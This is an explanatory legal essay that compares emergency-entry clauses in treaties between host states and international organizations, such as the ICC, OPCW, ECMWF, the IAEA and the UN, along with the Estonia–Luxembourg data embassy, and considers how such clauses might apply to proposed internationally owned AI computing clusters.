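# Emergency-entry clauses: when host authorities may enter the premises of international organizations

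## Why closed premises need a rule for emergencies

Treaties between an international organization and the state where it has its offices usually bar the state's police, firefighters, inspectors and other officials from the organization's buildings unless the organization consents. An emergency-entry clause in such a treaty says that officials may presume this consent when a fire or a comparable emergency breaks out. The Netherlands has agreed to such clauses with the International Criminal Court, the European police agency Europol and the Special Tribunal for Lebanon.

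Two agreements that writers often cite as examples have no emergency-entry clause: the 1947 agreement between the United Nations and the United States on the UN headquarters in New York, and the 1957 agreement between the International Atomic Energy Agency and Austria on the agency's seat in Vienna. The New York agreement preserves only the reasonable application of the host's fire protection regulations, and the Vienna agreement only that of its fire protection and sanitary regulations. These provisions keep the fire code in force inside the building, but they do not amount to express or presumed consent for a fire crew to enter.

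### International organizations and their premises

International organizations have no generally accepted legal definition, but lawyers broadly agree on their characteristics. *Protection and Effective Functioning of International Organizations* (Dikker Hupkes 2009), a Leiden University study of the bodies that the Netherlands hosts, lists four. An international agreement, normally a treaty, creates the organization. Its members are mainly states or other international organizations. International law governs it, rather than the law of any one country. It has at least one organ with a will distinct from that of its members. Shell and Amnesty International work in many countries but don't qualify, because private people founded them under national law. The International Air Transport Association, which represents the airline industry, once sent the Dutch foreign ministry extensive legal briefs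 arguing that it qualified, presumably to gain the tax privileges, but failed to persuade the ministry.

An international organization has no territory, so it must settle in a state, which becomes its host. The two usually conclude a headquarters agreement (also called a seat agreement), a treaty that sets the legal status of the organization's premises, property and staff. Multilateral treaties often add to these rules. A much-copied one is the 1947 convention on the UN's specialized agencies, such as the World Health Organization, which the Union of International Associations reprinted as *Convention on Privileges and Immunities of Specialized Agencies* (1988). Section 5 makes an agency's premises inviolable and its property, wherever it is and whoever holds it, immune from search, requisition, confiscation, expropriation and any other interference, with no exception for fire.

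Inviolability means that host authorities may not enter the premises to perform official duties without the organization's consent. The ground remains the host's territory and the host's criminal law still applies there, but the host gives up the power to enforce that law on the premises. Dikker Hupkes gives the example of a demonstrator who climbs an organization's fence and vandalizes the grounds. The Dutch police have jurisdiction over the crime, but to make the arrest they must wait until the demonstrator comes out or get permission to enter. Inviolability also rules out some interference that doesn't require entry, such as a legal measure that takes the building away from the organization.

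Most Dutch agreements define an organization's premises by use rather than ownership, so a rented floor qualifies while the organization works there. A lobby shared with other tenants is usually excluded. The definition for the Special Tribunal for Lebanon expressly covered installations and facilities as well as buildings.

The usual justification for inviolability is independence. If the host can send in inspectors at will, an organization cannot keep its files confidential, and its staff may begin to weigh the local government's reaction as they work. Every organization needs this independence to some degree, which is why Dikker Hupkes treats inviolability as the same for all of them once a treaty grants it. In that view, an organization's functions help determine which buildings count as premises, but not how strongly those buildings are protected.

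The agreements require consent from the head of the organization (a secretary-general, director-general or registrar, for instance) and usually let the head designate others to give it. A desk clerk who lets the police in after a fight in the lobby may have no power to do so. Even very senior officials can lack that power. The agreement for the UN's tribunal for the former Yugoslavia let the Registrar admit the Dutch authorities, but its provision on entry did not mention the tribunal's President. Consent also covers only the purpose and conditions for which the organization gave it. But Dikker Hupkes warns against applying the formalities too strictly. Police do not protect the organization's independence by refusing to help until the correct official arrives.

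### The duty to protect

The host must protect premises that it is barred from entering. Some headquarters agreements require due diligence, others require all effective and adequate measures, and some contain no express duty, although Dikker Hupkes argues that hosts owe every organization a duty to respond to threats that have already materialised. Most protection raises no difficulty because the host can provide it from the street, through measures such as patrols, barriers and an officer at the gate. Difficulty arises when the danger is inside, because the host may need to enter to deal with it.

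Suppose a fire starts at three in the morning. The head of the organization is on a flight, the deputy does not answer the phone, and the guard at the entrance has no authority to consent to entry. The fire crew must either break the rule on entry or let the building burn. Dikker Hupkes describes an "inherent friction" between the duty to protect the premises and the duty not to enter without consent. The agreement for the International Criminal Court contains both duties. It requires the Dutch authorities to take the necessary action to protect the Court's premises against fire, but expressly makes that duty subject to the paragraphs on inviolability and consent.

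Dikker Hupkes argues that a host's duty to protect an organization's premises does not imply permission to enter them. The duty arises from inviolability and so cannot override it, and consent can be presumed only where a legal instrument provides for it. Some scholars disagree, regarding the written clauses as expressions of a general rule that would hold without them. But the cautious view has a practical point in its favour, because a fire officer responding to an emergency is badly placed to settle that legal dispute. For organizations without a clause, such as the air traffic body Eurocontrol, Dikker Hupkes recommends that host and organization agree in advance, in a side letter, on the steps to follow.

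An emergency-entry clause treats the head of the organization as having consented to entry, rather than giving the host an independent right to enter. This legal fiction leaves the organization formally in control of access, which is probably part of why organizations that guard their independence closely, including international courts, have agreed to such clauses.

### Four questions for any emergency-entry clause

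Drafters have written the fiction in different ways, and a small change in wording can shift a good deal of power between the host authorities and the organization. The clauses differ on what event triggers them, who judges whether that event has occurred, whether officials must first try to reach the head of the organization, and what responders may do once inside.

Fire is the standard trigger, and most clauses add a more general term such as "disaster" or "emergency". The choice of term affects whether the clause covers other events, such as a gas leak, a bomb threat or a collapsed visitor. Dikker Hupkes assumes that medical emergencies are covered. The event must normally be serious enough to call for prompt protective action, so a waste-bin fire that a guard has already put out would hardly qualify. Some of the Dutch agreements, chiefly those for courts and for police and judicial bodies,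 also cover an emergency that the authorities reasonably believe is about to occur. This lets officials act before there are visible signs of an emergency, which is useful against a terrorist attack but also open to misuse.

The simpler clauses do not specify who judges whether an emergency justifies entry, and in practice the officials at the scene decide. Dikker Hupkes accepts this and gives them considerable discretion. A later review applies a more objective test, but it should still presume that the authorities judged adequately unless there is clear evidence to the contrary. This presumption comes from the general principle of good faith between host and organization, not from the wording of any clause. It protects an honest fire brigade, but it also makes a suspected pretext hard to prove, because the organization would have to produce the clear evidence, quite possibly about events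 in a building that its staff had just evacuated.

Some clauses presume consent only if officials could not reach the head of the organization, or the head's delegate, in time. Trying to reach them can delay entry by minutes, which matters in a fast fire. But this condition gives the organization something close to a veto, because if officials reach the head and the head refuses, they cannot presume consent under the clause. Other agreements, including the one for the European Space Agency's technical centre at Noordwijk, omit the condition. Dikker Hupkes advises officials to attempt contact under these agreements too if time allows, and in any case to notify the head as soon as circumstances permit. This advice rests on good faith and cooperation, so an organization that wants a firm safeguard would do better to have the condition in the text.

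The clauses tend to give the least detail on what responders may do once inside. The Dutch ones authorise entry, sometimes "necessary" entry, and do not list any further powers. Dikker Hupkes reads "necessary" into all of them, arguing that a clause about emergencies can only cover entry that serves to deal with the emergency. This seems right, and it would exclude a search of the organization's files. It still leaves open whether a crew may cut the electricity, force internal doors, order staff out or carry equipment into the yard when it needs to, and who decides when the emergency is over and the crew must leave. Property immunity is also a separate privilege from the inviolability of premises, so a clause that presumes consent to entry does not, on its wording, permit officials to seize or search what they find.

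### Proposals for internationally owned AI clusters

Most of the premises covered by emergency-entry clauses hold offices, courtrooms and archives. Since 2025 several authors have proposed that groups of states jointly own an AI cluster, a large set of linked AI chips with the power, cooling and storage to train or run advanced AI models, so that no single government controls the most capable systems. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025) puts the American share of the world's AI computing capacity at about 75 percent, against 15 for China and 5 for the European Union. Any shared cluster would have a host state with its own police and fire service. If the owner were an international organization with a headquarters agreement, the server halls could be inviolable premises, and an emergency-entry clause would be one of the few lawful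 ways for the host to enter without permission. Partners at Baker Botts, writing for Bloomberg Law, describe similar protection in treaties for "data embassies", under which a host state would accept that a data centre's premises are inviolable and exempt from search and requisition. An ordinary company would not have this protection. Nick Bostrom's *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* describes an internationally owned AI company that would remain subject to the laws of its home state, whose government could even shut down its development work.

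The proposals reflect different levels of trust in the host. Petropoulos, Pataki and colleagues (2025), in *Building CERN for AI*, see the host mainly as a contributor that might pay for the computing hub on its soil. They would set up the project as a Joint Undertaking, a type of EU research body, because founding a new intergovernmental organization would take too long. Abecassis and colleagues want a few core facilities and as little reliance as possible on computers in non-member states, where a provider could tamper with the system or cut off access. They worry about outsiders and treat a member state as a safe host, and they leave the legal form to the founders. The philosopher William MacAskill is much more suspicious of the host. In Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), he proposes a new intergovernmental organization to build artificial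 general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do essentially all economically useful work more cheaply than people. The United States would host half of the project's computing power and hold 52 percent of the votes. To guard against the United States seizing the data centres once AGI exists, the plan would give the leaders of every founding member access to kill switches. The project would also, if feasible, encrypt the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained system) and divide them among the founders, two-thirds of whom would have to agree before anyone could decrypt them. These safeguards are technical, and the draft treaty that accompanies the plan has no article on the inviolability of the data centres or on who may enter them in a fire.

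## The wording of emergency-entry clauses compared

The drafters of a headquarters agreement for an internationally owned AI cluster will probably borrow from existing agreements, whose emergency-entry clauses differ considerably. The narrowest clause lets officials enter only during a fire or disaster, and only after they have failed to get consent. The broadest clauses let officials enter without calling anyone first, either when they reasonably believe an accident is about to happen or, in one Italian agreement, to pursue a crime.

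The table below compares seven clauses. Dikker Hupkes quotes the Dutch ones, which cover the Iran–US Claims Tribunal, the Permanent Court of Arbitration (a body in The Hague that administers arbitrations involving states), the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) and two criminal courts. The other three are from Germany, Italy and Luxembourg. ECMWF's *Branch Office of the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts in Bonn* contains the clause Germany agreed to for the Bonn office of that intergovernmental forecasting body. EMBL's *European Molecular Biology Laboratory Programme in Monterotondo* contains the clause Italy agreed to for a biology laboratory near Rome. The *Agreement between the Grand Duchy of Luxembourg and the Republic of Estonia* (2017), printed by Luxembourg's parliament, the Chambre des Députés, contains the clause for a data centre in Luxembourg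 that holds Estonian government data.

| Agreement | Trigger | Who judges | Must officials try to reach the head? | What responders may do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iran–US Claims Tribunal–Netherlands (1990) | Fire or other disaster requiring prompt protective action | Not stated | Yes. Express consent must have been impossible to obtain | Enter |
| Permanent Court of Arbitration–Netherlands (1999) | Any situation posing an immediate threat to life or property | Not stated | Yes | Enter |
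| Special Tribunal for Lebanon and International Criminal Court–Netherlands (both 2007) | Fire or other emergency requiring prompt protective action, including one about to occur | The authorities, if they have reasonable cause for their belief | Yes. The Registrar and the Registrar's delegate must both be out of reach in the time available | Make "any necessary entry" |
| OPCW–Netherlands (1997) | None stated | Not stated | Yes. The Director-General and the representative must be out of reach in the time available | Enter |
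| ECMWF–Germany (Bonn) | Fire or other accident requiring immediate safety measures, including one about to occur | The authorities, if they have reasonable cause for their belief | No | Have "any necessary access" |
| EMBL–Italy (Monterotondo) | Natural calamity, fire or other disaster requiring prompt protective action for security and public safety; also the prosecution of certain crimes | Not stated | No | Enter |
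| Estonia–Luxembourg (2017) | Fire or other emergency that requires immediate protective measures and could endanger safety | Not stated | No | Enter |

### What counts as an emergency

The trigger in the Claims Tribunal's agreement, "fire or other disaster requiring prompt protective action", matches the 1963 Vienna Convention on Consular Relations word for word. "Disaster" sets a high threshold. A burst pipe above an archive needs quick action, but few people would call it a disaster. Most of the other Dutch agreements use "emergency", which fits smaller events better.

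The Permanent Court of Arbitration's agreement requires only an immediate threat to life or property, without naming any type of event. This is stricter than the usual formula in one respect, because a fault can call for prompt action some time before it threatens anything immediately. It is also looser, because a threat to property is enough by itself. The phrase does not specify whose property, so a danger to the house next door might qualify.

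The difference is larger for a building that contains many machines and few people. Suppose the cooling fails at night in an empty computer hall and the hardware begins to overheat. That is an immediate threat to property, so it would meet the Permanent Court of Arbitration's test. It probably would not count as a disaster under the Claims Tribunal's agreement. The Estonian agreement requires an emergency that "could constitute a danger for safety" as well as a need for immediate measures. Damage to hardware alone fits that wording poorly unless "safety" includes the safety of equipment. But the clause requires only that the emergency "could" be dangerous, and a host could easily argue that overheating electrical equipment could start a fire.

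The Bonn agreement covers a fire or other "accident". In ordinary English a deliberate attack is not an accident, although the clause would still cover a fire started by an attacker. An armed intruder would therefore fit the Bonn clause less well than the clauses for the two criminal courts, which refer to emergencies. Under Article 9 of the Bonn agreement, the head of the office decides whether to call in police against intruders, and the German authorities must send them into the premises on request.

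### False alarms and emergencies that have not yet happened

Two of the clauses in the table contain imminence wording, which covers emergencies that the authorities reasonably believe are about to occur or have already occurred. Covering the latter may matter more often, because it protects officials who make an honest mistake.

A fire crew that answers an automatic alarm usually can't tell from the street whether anything is burning. If the alarm turns out to be false, the Claims Tribunal's clause, read strictly, gives no basis for presuming consent, because there was no fire. The crew would have to rely on a generous reading. Under the wording for the Special Tribunal for Lebanon, the crew's entry would be covered if it had reasonable cause to believe that there was a fire and could not reach the Registrar or the Registrar's delegate in time.

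Imminence wording also changes what the two sides would argue about afterwards. Without it, they would argue about whether there was an emergency, and the organization would often know more about that than the host, since the event took place in its own building. With it, the question would be whether what the authorities knew justified their belief, so the organization could lose even if it proved that nothing was wrong in its building. The evidence might be a call to the police or an intelligence report, which the host holds and may be unwilling to disclose.

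"Reasonable cause" requires some factual basis, so a hunch would not be enough. The feared emergency must also be on the premises and need prompt protective action. A general worry about what an organization does there would not meet either condition. Dikker Hupkes suggests that the simpler clauses, given their purpose, can sometimes be read to allow preventive entry too. If so, the express wording adds less than it seems to for emergencies that have not yet happened, though it would still protect a crew that answers a false alarm.

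### The duty to call first

Emergency-entry clauses differ in how they word the contact condition, which requires host authorities to try to reach the head of the organization first. These differences could affect whether the authorities may enter when the head answers and refuses.

For the two criminal courts, the condition is that officials can contact neither the Registrar nor the staff member the Registrar has designated, so a refusal from either one stands. Under the Claims Tribunal's agreement, the condition is that it was not possible to obtain the President's express consent. A host could argue that a refusal meets this condition, because officials who are refused have been unable to obtain consent. The argument is weak, since it is odd to presume consent from someone who has just refused it. But the courts' wording rules it out, so a drafter who wants to protect the organization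 should prefer that wording.

The Claims Tribunal's clause is stricter about time than the courts' clause, which refers to contact "in time" and so lets a crew facing a fast fire stop seeking consent after a short attempt. The tribunal's clause omits those words. Read literally, it requires officials to keep trying until consent has become impossible to obtain, although any sensible reading would take the fire into account.

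In practice, the value of a contact condition depends on whether officials can reach someone with authority to consent. If the organization designates a duty officer who has that authority and can be reached at any hour, officials will rarely be able to rely on the presumption of consent, and the organization will make nearly every decision about entry itself. If the only person with authority is often travelling, officials need only make a few unanswered calls before relying on the presumption. Under the Bonn, Monterotondo and Luxembourg clauses, a duty officer is still useful for guiding the crew but has no formal role in deciding whether it may enter.

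Article 7(5) of the OPCW's agreement begins with a fire-regulation proviso like the one in the New York agreement. Under the next sentence, the Director-General's consent to entry is presumed if neither the Director-General nor an authorised representative can be reached in time. That sentence mentions no fire, disaster or emergency, so taken alone it could allow officials to enter for almost any purpose when neither person can be reached in time. The words "in time" suggest urgency, and the preceding sentence concerns fire, so the drafters presumably had an emergency in mind. Dikker Hupkes treats the sentence as an emergency-entry clause but also describes it as requiring no effort to obtain consent, which is hard to reconcile with its wording. Officials can hardly know that they cannot reach someone in time unless they have tried or have good reason to think that trying is useless.

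Small differences in sentence structure greatly affect when these clauses apply. Like the OPCW's agreement, the agreement for the Permanent Court of Arbitration contains the fire-regulation proviso, which applies there whether or not there is a fire. The agreement for UNU-MERIT, a United Nations University institute in Maastricht, has nearly the same words, but its drafters joined the sentences differently, so according to Dikker Hupkes the proviso applies only in emergencies.

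### Entry to pursue crimes

The clause for the European Molecular Biology Laboratory's site at Monterotondo, section 7(b), presumes the Director General's consent to entry in emergencies and also "when crimes shall be prosecuted". The second ground excludes crimes committed in the exercise of the laboratory's official activity.

This part of the clause does not require urgency. Italian police could arrive weeks after a theft to investigate it, during office hours and with the Director General in the building, and the agreement would still presume consent. At most other organizations, the police would have to ask for it. The laboratory's exclusion from the rule is also less secure than it looks. An assault in the car park is clearly outside official activity and the design of an experiment is inside it, but fraud in the purchase of laboratory equipment could fall on either side. The clause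 does not specify who decides, so investigators will make the first decision themselves. The laboratory can take the dispute to arbitration under Section 24, but each side has thirty days just to appoint its arbitrator.

Section 7(d) separately limits what the police could take away. It protects the laboratory's property and files from sequestration, requisition, confiscation, expropriation and any form of administrative or judicial constraint, provided the laboratory uses them directly for its institutional goals. Searches are not listed, though a search may well count as a constraint. An employee's own phone is not the laboratory's property, so this protection would not cover it.

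The agreement also gives the host routine reasons to be on the site. Italy keeps title to the buildings and must install and maintain the emergency power equipment. Public utilities may ask to inspect and repair their pipes and conduits under conditions that do not prevent the laboratory from working. A similar arrangement at a computing site would put the host in charge of backup power, which could matter as much as any right of entry.

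### How common each element was in the Netherlands

Dikker Hupkes lists the Dutch agreements that contain each element, so the resulting count covers one host state in 2009. It includes the 1973 protocol of the European Patent Organisation, which is a multilateral treaty, and the agreements for the Rwanda tribunal and the Special Court for Sierra Leone, which Dikker Hupkes cites alongside the Yugoslavia tribunal's agreement.

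| Wording | Number | Bodies |
|---|---|---|
| Contact condition, no imminence wording | 5 | Iran–US Claims Tribunal, Permanent Court of Arbitration, UNESCO, UNU-MERIT, Benelux intellectual property organization |
| Contact condition and imminence wording | 7 | International Criminal Court, tribunals for Lebanon, Yugoslavia and Rwanda, Special Court for Sierra Leone, Eurojust, Europol |
| Neither | 6 | European Space Agency's technical centre, European Patent Organisation, UN Environment Programme, International Organization for Migration, Common Fund for Commodities, an agricultural cooperation centre |
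| Contact condition, no stated trigger | 1 | OPCW |
| No emergency-entry clause | 6 | Eurocontrol, two NATO bodies, Dutch Language Union, offices of the European Parliament and European Commission |

Of the nineteen instruments with a clause, thirteen had a contact condition, and seven of those thirteen also had imminence wording. The courts and police bodies thus accepted early entry by the host but kept the right to be asked. The Bonn agreement allows entry on a mere belief without a call first, which none of the nineteen did, so it is more favourable to the host on these two points than any instrument in the Dutch survey.

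Eurojust, which coordinates prosecutors in the EU, and Europol have the same clause as the courts, except that it refers to "entry" rather than "necessary entry". Even if "necessary" is implied, as Dikker Hupkes argues, the word is easy to include and gives an organization a basis for objecting when the host sends more officers than the problem requires.

### The weather centre's three hosts

ECMWF is a useful comparison for an AI cluster because it is an intergovernmental organization that depends on large computers. Its *Convention and Protocol* lists separate hosting agreements with the United Kingdom, Italy and Germany.

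The British agreement of 1977 contains no presumption of consent. Article 18, as printed in ECMWF's *Headquarters Agreement* (1997), allows the authorities to send the Director a reasoned request for access when they need it for purposes set out in the Centre's protocol on privileges and immunities. The Director or an appointed representative decides each request and can attach conditions. Another article allows the authorities to take protective measures inside the premises at the Director's request. The United Kingdom also promises to use its best endeavours to supply the Centre with fire protection, which the agreement lists as a public service alongside electricity and water. The agreement does not specify how a fire crew should proceed if no one is there to let it in.

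The Centre held an international competition to choose a site for its new data centre. Italy won against Iceland, Finland, Luxembourg and the United Kingdom, offering a site in Bologna in a former tobacco factory that belongs to the region of Emilia-Romagna. *Ratifica ed esecuzione dell'Accordo* (2017), a bill by Italian ministers that the Senate published, describes the process. The Centre's Council kept a Finnish site at Kajaani in reserve in case the talks with Italy failed. Italy's interior and defence ministries took part in those talks, which covered privileges and immunities as well as technical matters. The two sides signed the agreement on 22 June 2017, and Italy ratified it by Law 170 of 27 November 2017, according to the Camera dei deputati, the lower house.

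Competition among potential hosts gives an organization bargaining power that it loses once it has moved in. Italy evidently wanted the data centre, since it committed 4 million euros a year to the Centre from 2019 and about 40 million euros for the buildings. An AI project that still had several possible hosts could use the same bargaining power to press for a contact condition or a narrowly defined trigger.

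The Bologna agreement sets out privileges and immunities in its second annex, in line with the Centre's 1973 protocol. The ministers' summary does not describe how the annex treats emergencies. The Centre's other agreements do not indicate its likely terms, since the British agreement has no presumption of consent and the German one has a broad presumption. According to the summary, disputes go in the last resort to arbitration under the Centre's founding convention.

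The Centre's Council decided in December 2020 to open an office in Bonn, and the German agreement followed. Article 6(4) presumes that the head of the office consents to "any necessary access", whether or not the authorities have tried to contact the head. But other paragraphs restrict what the host can do with that access, and they would be worth copying in an agreement for a computing site.

Article 6(2) obliges the German authorities to ensure that the Centre does not lose possession of the premises, or any part of them, without its explicit consent. The emergency-entry clause presumes consent only to access. A fire crew may therefore enter a room, but the authorities cannot rely on presumed consent to keep it. Most clauses in the table have no companion rule that distinguishes as clearly between entering premises and taking them over.

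The same paragraph bars officials from searching, seizing, confiscating, withholding or expropriating the Centre's assets. The only exception is for accidents involving the Centre's vehicles, so the ban also applies during a fire. A firefighter who carries a computer out of a smoke-filled room has probably not seized it, but officials who then refuse to give it back have withheld it. Article 6(5), which requires the authorities to protect the premises against fire, is expressly subject to these rules. Article 8 extends the protection of the Centre's archives to all media it uses and the information on them, so a right to enter the room does not include a right to read the disks.

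The agreement defines "premises" to include furnishings, fixtures and equipment as well as the buildings. Access to the premises may therefore include access to the machines, if the emergency makes it necessary. The agreement does not specify when access ends, and Article 6(4) does not require the authorities to report afterwards on what they did.

### The Estonian data embassy

The agreement between Estonia and Luxembourg of 20 June 2017 was written specifically for a data centre. According to e-Estonia's *Data embassy*, the site can store backups and run Estonia's most critical government services, and it remains fully under Estonian control. If responders cut the power, they might interrupt a government service in Estonia.

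It is an agreement between two states and involves no international organization, so it is not a headquarters agreement. The data centre is not legally an embassy either. Luxembourg's government told its parliament that the Vienna Convention on Diplomatic Relations had inspired many of the privileges but did not apply. The government also compared the project to data centres that international organizations already had in Luxembourg, which suggests that it did not regard the legal problem as very different.

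Article 3 of the agreement between Estonia and Luxembourg makes the premises inviolable and bars Luxembourg's administrative, judicial, military and police officials from entering without the prior approval of Estonia's authorised representative. It presumes this approval in a fire or other emergency that requires immediate protective measures and could endanger safety. The clause does not mention imminent emergencies, so it does not expressly cover entry on a false alarm. It also does not require Luxembourg to contact the representative before an emergency entry, although Article 10 requires Estonia to tell Luxembourg through diplomatic channels who the representative is.

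The Chambre des Députés' text protects the room, the equipment and the data in different words. The room is exempt from search, requisition, attachment and execution. The data count as Estonian archives and have the same exemptions, and nothing in Article 6 suspends their protection during a fire. The servers and licences have immunity "from every form of legal process". That phrase clearly covers a court order or a warrant, but it may not cover a police officer who removes a server without either, because such an act may not count as legal process. Luxembourg's government told parliament that the equipment would be exempt from seizure, which helps Estonia argue that the immunity covers such a removal. The Bonn agreement avoids this problem by expressly listing seizure and withholding.

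The definition of the premises covers only a dedicated data centre space that Luxembourg provides and leases to Estonia in full working condition. Power and cooling equipment elsewhere in the building seems to fall outside that space. If so, Luxembourg's officials could reach the equipment without any presumed approval, and the emergency-entry clause would not govern what they did there. Article 4 offers some protection because it requires Luxembourg to protect the premises against damage as well as it protects its own. A drafter for an AI cluster would still do better to include the equipment in the definition.

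The agreement gives individuals no privileges or immunities. An Estonian engineer on site during an emergency would have no personal immunity if the Luxembourg police ordered them to leave or to explain how to shut down a system. An organization that wants its staff to be able to refuse such orders has to provide for that separately.

As a state, Estonia can protest through its diplomats or demand arbitration by a panel of three, two of whom the parties appoint within two months of the request. If the appointments stall for three months, either party can ask the President of the International Court of Justice to make them. This procedure could settle who was right about an entry, but far too late to remove responders from the room. The agreement provides more carefully for its own termination, which takes effect 24 months after notice. Luxembourg must then hand the data and equipment only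 to Estonia's representative. If it cannot identify one, it must protect them as it would its own archives until a legal representative appears. The agreement has no similar rule for equipment that responders remove in an emergency, though one would be simple to write.

Monaco opened a second site of this type in July 2021, according to luxembourg.public.lu's *E-embassies in Luxembourg*.

### Recent agreements

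Presumed consent still appears in new agreements. The UK Government's *UK European Forest Institute Host Country Agreement* (2024) lets officials presume permission to enter the forestry research body's premises in a fire or other emergency that requires prompt protective action. The United Kingdom did not agree to such a presumption for the weather centre in 1977. Two agreements are too few to establish a change of policy, but they show that one host can accept different rules for different organizations.

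Italy agreed to a similar presumption for the Rome office of the European Asylum Support Office, an EU agency. According to a summary from the Italian Senate, it covers emergencies that need immediate protective measures. Dikker Hupkes points out that the European Communities' older protocol on privileges contained no such rule. An organization can thus acquire an emergency-entry clause through an agreement with a particular host even if its general treaty has none.

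On 16 July 2026, 29 countries signed an agreement in Shanghai to establish the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, an independent intergovernmental body headquartered there. It may be the first large test of emergency-entry clauses for an organization devoted to AI. Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026) describes the organization's purpose as international cooperation and governance, and does not mention a shared computing cluster or any terms for the premises. If the organization later acquires its own computing cluster, the definition of its premises and the wording on entry will matter much more than they would for an office.

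## New York and Vienna: agreements without presumed consent

The UN's headquarters agreement with the United States (1947) and the IAEA's with Austria (1957) predate all seven agreements in the first table, and neither presumes consent to entry in an emergency. Both hosts still have other means of gaining entry. The organizations must respect local fire rules and admit utility workers, and the IAEA must agree on safeguards with Austria for hazardous technical facilities. A host may also claim a right to act for its national security, which could justify entry in many more situations than a fire.

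### Consent without an exception

Section 9(a) of the UN headquarters agreement (United Nations, 1947) makes the headquarters district in Manhattan inviolable. Federal, state and local officials may enter it to perform official duties only with the Secretary-General's consent and on conditions the Secretary-General has agreed to. The section does not mention fire, disaster or any other emergency. A city firefighter answering an alarm is a local official on official duty and so, on the section's wording, needs consent to enter.

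Section 9(a) in the IAEA's *The Texts of the Agency's Agreements with the Republic of Austria* (1959) follows the same pattern with a few changes. It covers Austrian officials and any "other person exercising any public authority", so Austria could not avoid the rule by giving official powers to a private contractor. Consent must come from the Director General, a term that Section 1 defines to include any officer designated to act on the Director General's behalf. The New York agreement has no such definition, though nothing in it prevents the Secretary-General from delegating. Delegation matters more here than under an agreement with an emergency-entry clause, because a fire crew that cannot reach anyone with authority to consent cannot presume consent.

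In Vienna, officials need "express consent" to serve legal papers or seize private property on the premises, but only "consent" to enter. This difference gives Austria a slight textual argument that consent to entry can be implied, which is relevant to the dispute over whether silence still allows emergency entry. The New York text uses "consent" for both.

Officials who enter with consent may not take possession of the premises. Section 2(c) of the Vienna agreement requires the Austrian authorities to ensure that the IAEA does not lose possession of any part of its seat without its express consent. The Bonn agreement for the weather centre included a similar requirement more than sixty years later. Section 3 of the New York agreement protects the UN against losing its property in the district unless the UN stops using it. Section 20 of the Vienna agreement gives the IAEA's property, wherever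 it is, the same immunity from search, confiscation and other interference as the 1947 convention gives the property of the UN's specialized agencies. Again, there is no exception for emergencies, so a computer that firefighters carry into the street remains protected.

Both agreements allow the parties to conclude supplemental agreements, so a lawyer advising on a particular building would have to check those too. Section 49(c) of the Vienna agreement contains a most-favoured-organization rule, which requires Austria to extend to the IAEA any better terms it grants another intergovernmental organization. Austria could not use this rule to import an emergency-entry clause from a later agreement, because such a clause favours the host.

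### What the fire-regulation proviso does

The fire-regulation proviso in the New York agreement limits the UN's power to override local law. Under Section 7(b), American law, including the local fire code, applies in the district unless the agreement or the UN's 1946 convention on privileges provides otherwise. Section 8 allows the UN to make its own regulations where it needs them to carry out its functions, and a local law that conflicts with one of them stops applying to the extent of the conflict. If the United States objects, the dispute goes to arbitration, and the UN's regulation prevails in the meantime. The proviso, which is the last sentence of Section 8, states that "this section" does not prevent the reasonable application of American fire protection regulations, so the UN cannot replace the city's fire code with a weaker one of its own.

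The proviso in the New York agreement limits only Section 8, while the rule on entry is in Section 9. The proviso in the agreement for the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) refers to "this Article", and the same article governs entry. Dikker Hupkes therefore regards the OPCW's proviso as an exceptional limit on inviolability itself. That reading is much harder to defend for the New York agreement or the Vienna one, whose proviso is also confined to "this section".

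Suppose the local code requires sprinklers in a computer room and a yearly inspection by a fire officer. The UN has to install the sprinklers, but the officer needs consent under Section 9 because the inspection is an official duty performed inside the district. The UN could invite the officer, or have its own engineers do the inspection and send the city their report. The United States might reply that nobody can apply a fire code without checking compliance, so the UN would prevent the code's "reasonable application" if it turned away every inspector. This is a good argument that the UN ought to consent, but it does not show that the inspector may enter without consent. The remedy for an unjustified refusal is arbitration under Section 21.

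Fire protection also appears in Section 17, in a list of public services that includes electricity, water and snow removal. The American authorities must use their powers to ensure the supply of these services "to the extent requested by the Secretary-General". The UN could therefore give standing consent by asking in advance for fire crews to answer every alarm, on conditions that it sets. This consent would achieve most of what an emergency-entry clause does, but the UN could withdraw it.

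In Vienna, Section 8(c) preserves sanitary regulations as well as fire protection regulations. The sanitary rules would mostly concern kitchens, toilets and drains in an office building, but they could matter more at a computing site, because cooling towers that evaporate water can spread the bacteria that cause Legionnaires' disease. Austrian rules on treating and testing the water would probably bind the organization. As with the fire code, a duty to follow these rules would not entitle an inspector to enter.

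### Utility workers and police

Both agreements expressly provide for access to work on utilities. In Annex 2 of the New York agreement, the Secretary-General agrees to give passes to authorised city and state employees so that they can inspect, repair, maintain, reconstruct and relocate utilities, conduits, mains and sewers in the district. Section 12(c) of the Vienna agreement requires the Director General, on request, to make suitable arrangements for representatives of public service bodies to do the same work. Neither agreement makes a similar promise for fire inspectors, which is further evidence that the fire-regulation proviso does not authorise them to enter.

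Utility access does not depend on an emergency. Issuing a pass is a form of consent, so it is consistent with Section 9, but the organization has promised passes in advance and would breach the agreement by refusing one. The Vienna text also requires that the work not "unreasonably disturb" the Agency's functions. The New York annex sets a comparable condition only for underground construction, and the city must also consult the Secretary-General before that construction begins.

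A morning without power is usually tolerable for an office, but it might destroy expensive work in a long computation on an AI cluster. The right to "relocate" utilities could also extend to the cluster's power supply. An agreement for a cluster could keep this access but require a notice period and an escort, and bar utility workers from the computer halls unless the fault is there.

The host also has some leverage without entering the premises, because it has powers over the supply of electricity and water. If services fail or may fail, both agreements require the host to treat the organization's needs as equal in importance to those of essential government agencies. Deliberately singling out the organization for a power cut would breach this duty. A shortage that also affected government agencies might not, though it would disrupt a large cluster more than a ministry.

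The police have less access than utility workers. The hosts must use due diligence to protect the premises from intruders and nearby disturbances, but police may enter to keep order only if the head of the organization asks them to. In New York the UN can also ask them to remove people from the district. Neither agreement allows the host to decide for itself that order inside has broken down. The organizations must keep the premises from becoming a refuge for people avoiding arrest. If an organization fails to do so, the host has a grievance but the premises remain inviolable, a point Dikker Hupkes makes about such duties in general.

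### Technical facilities that the host considers dangerous

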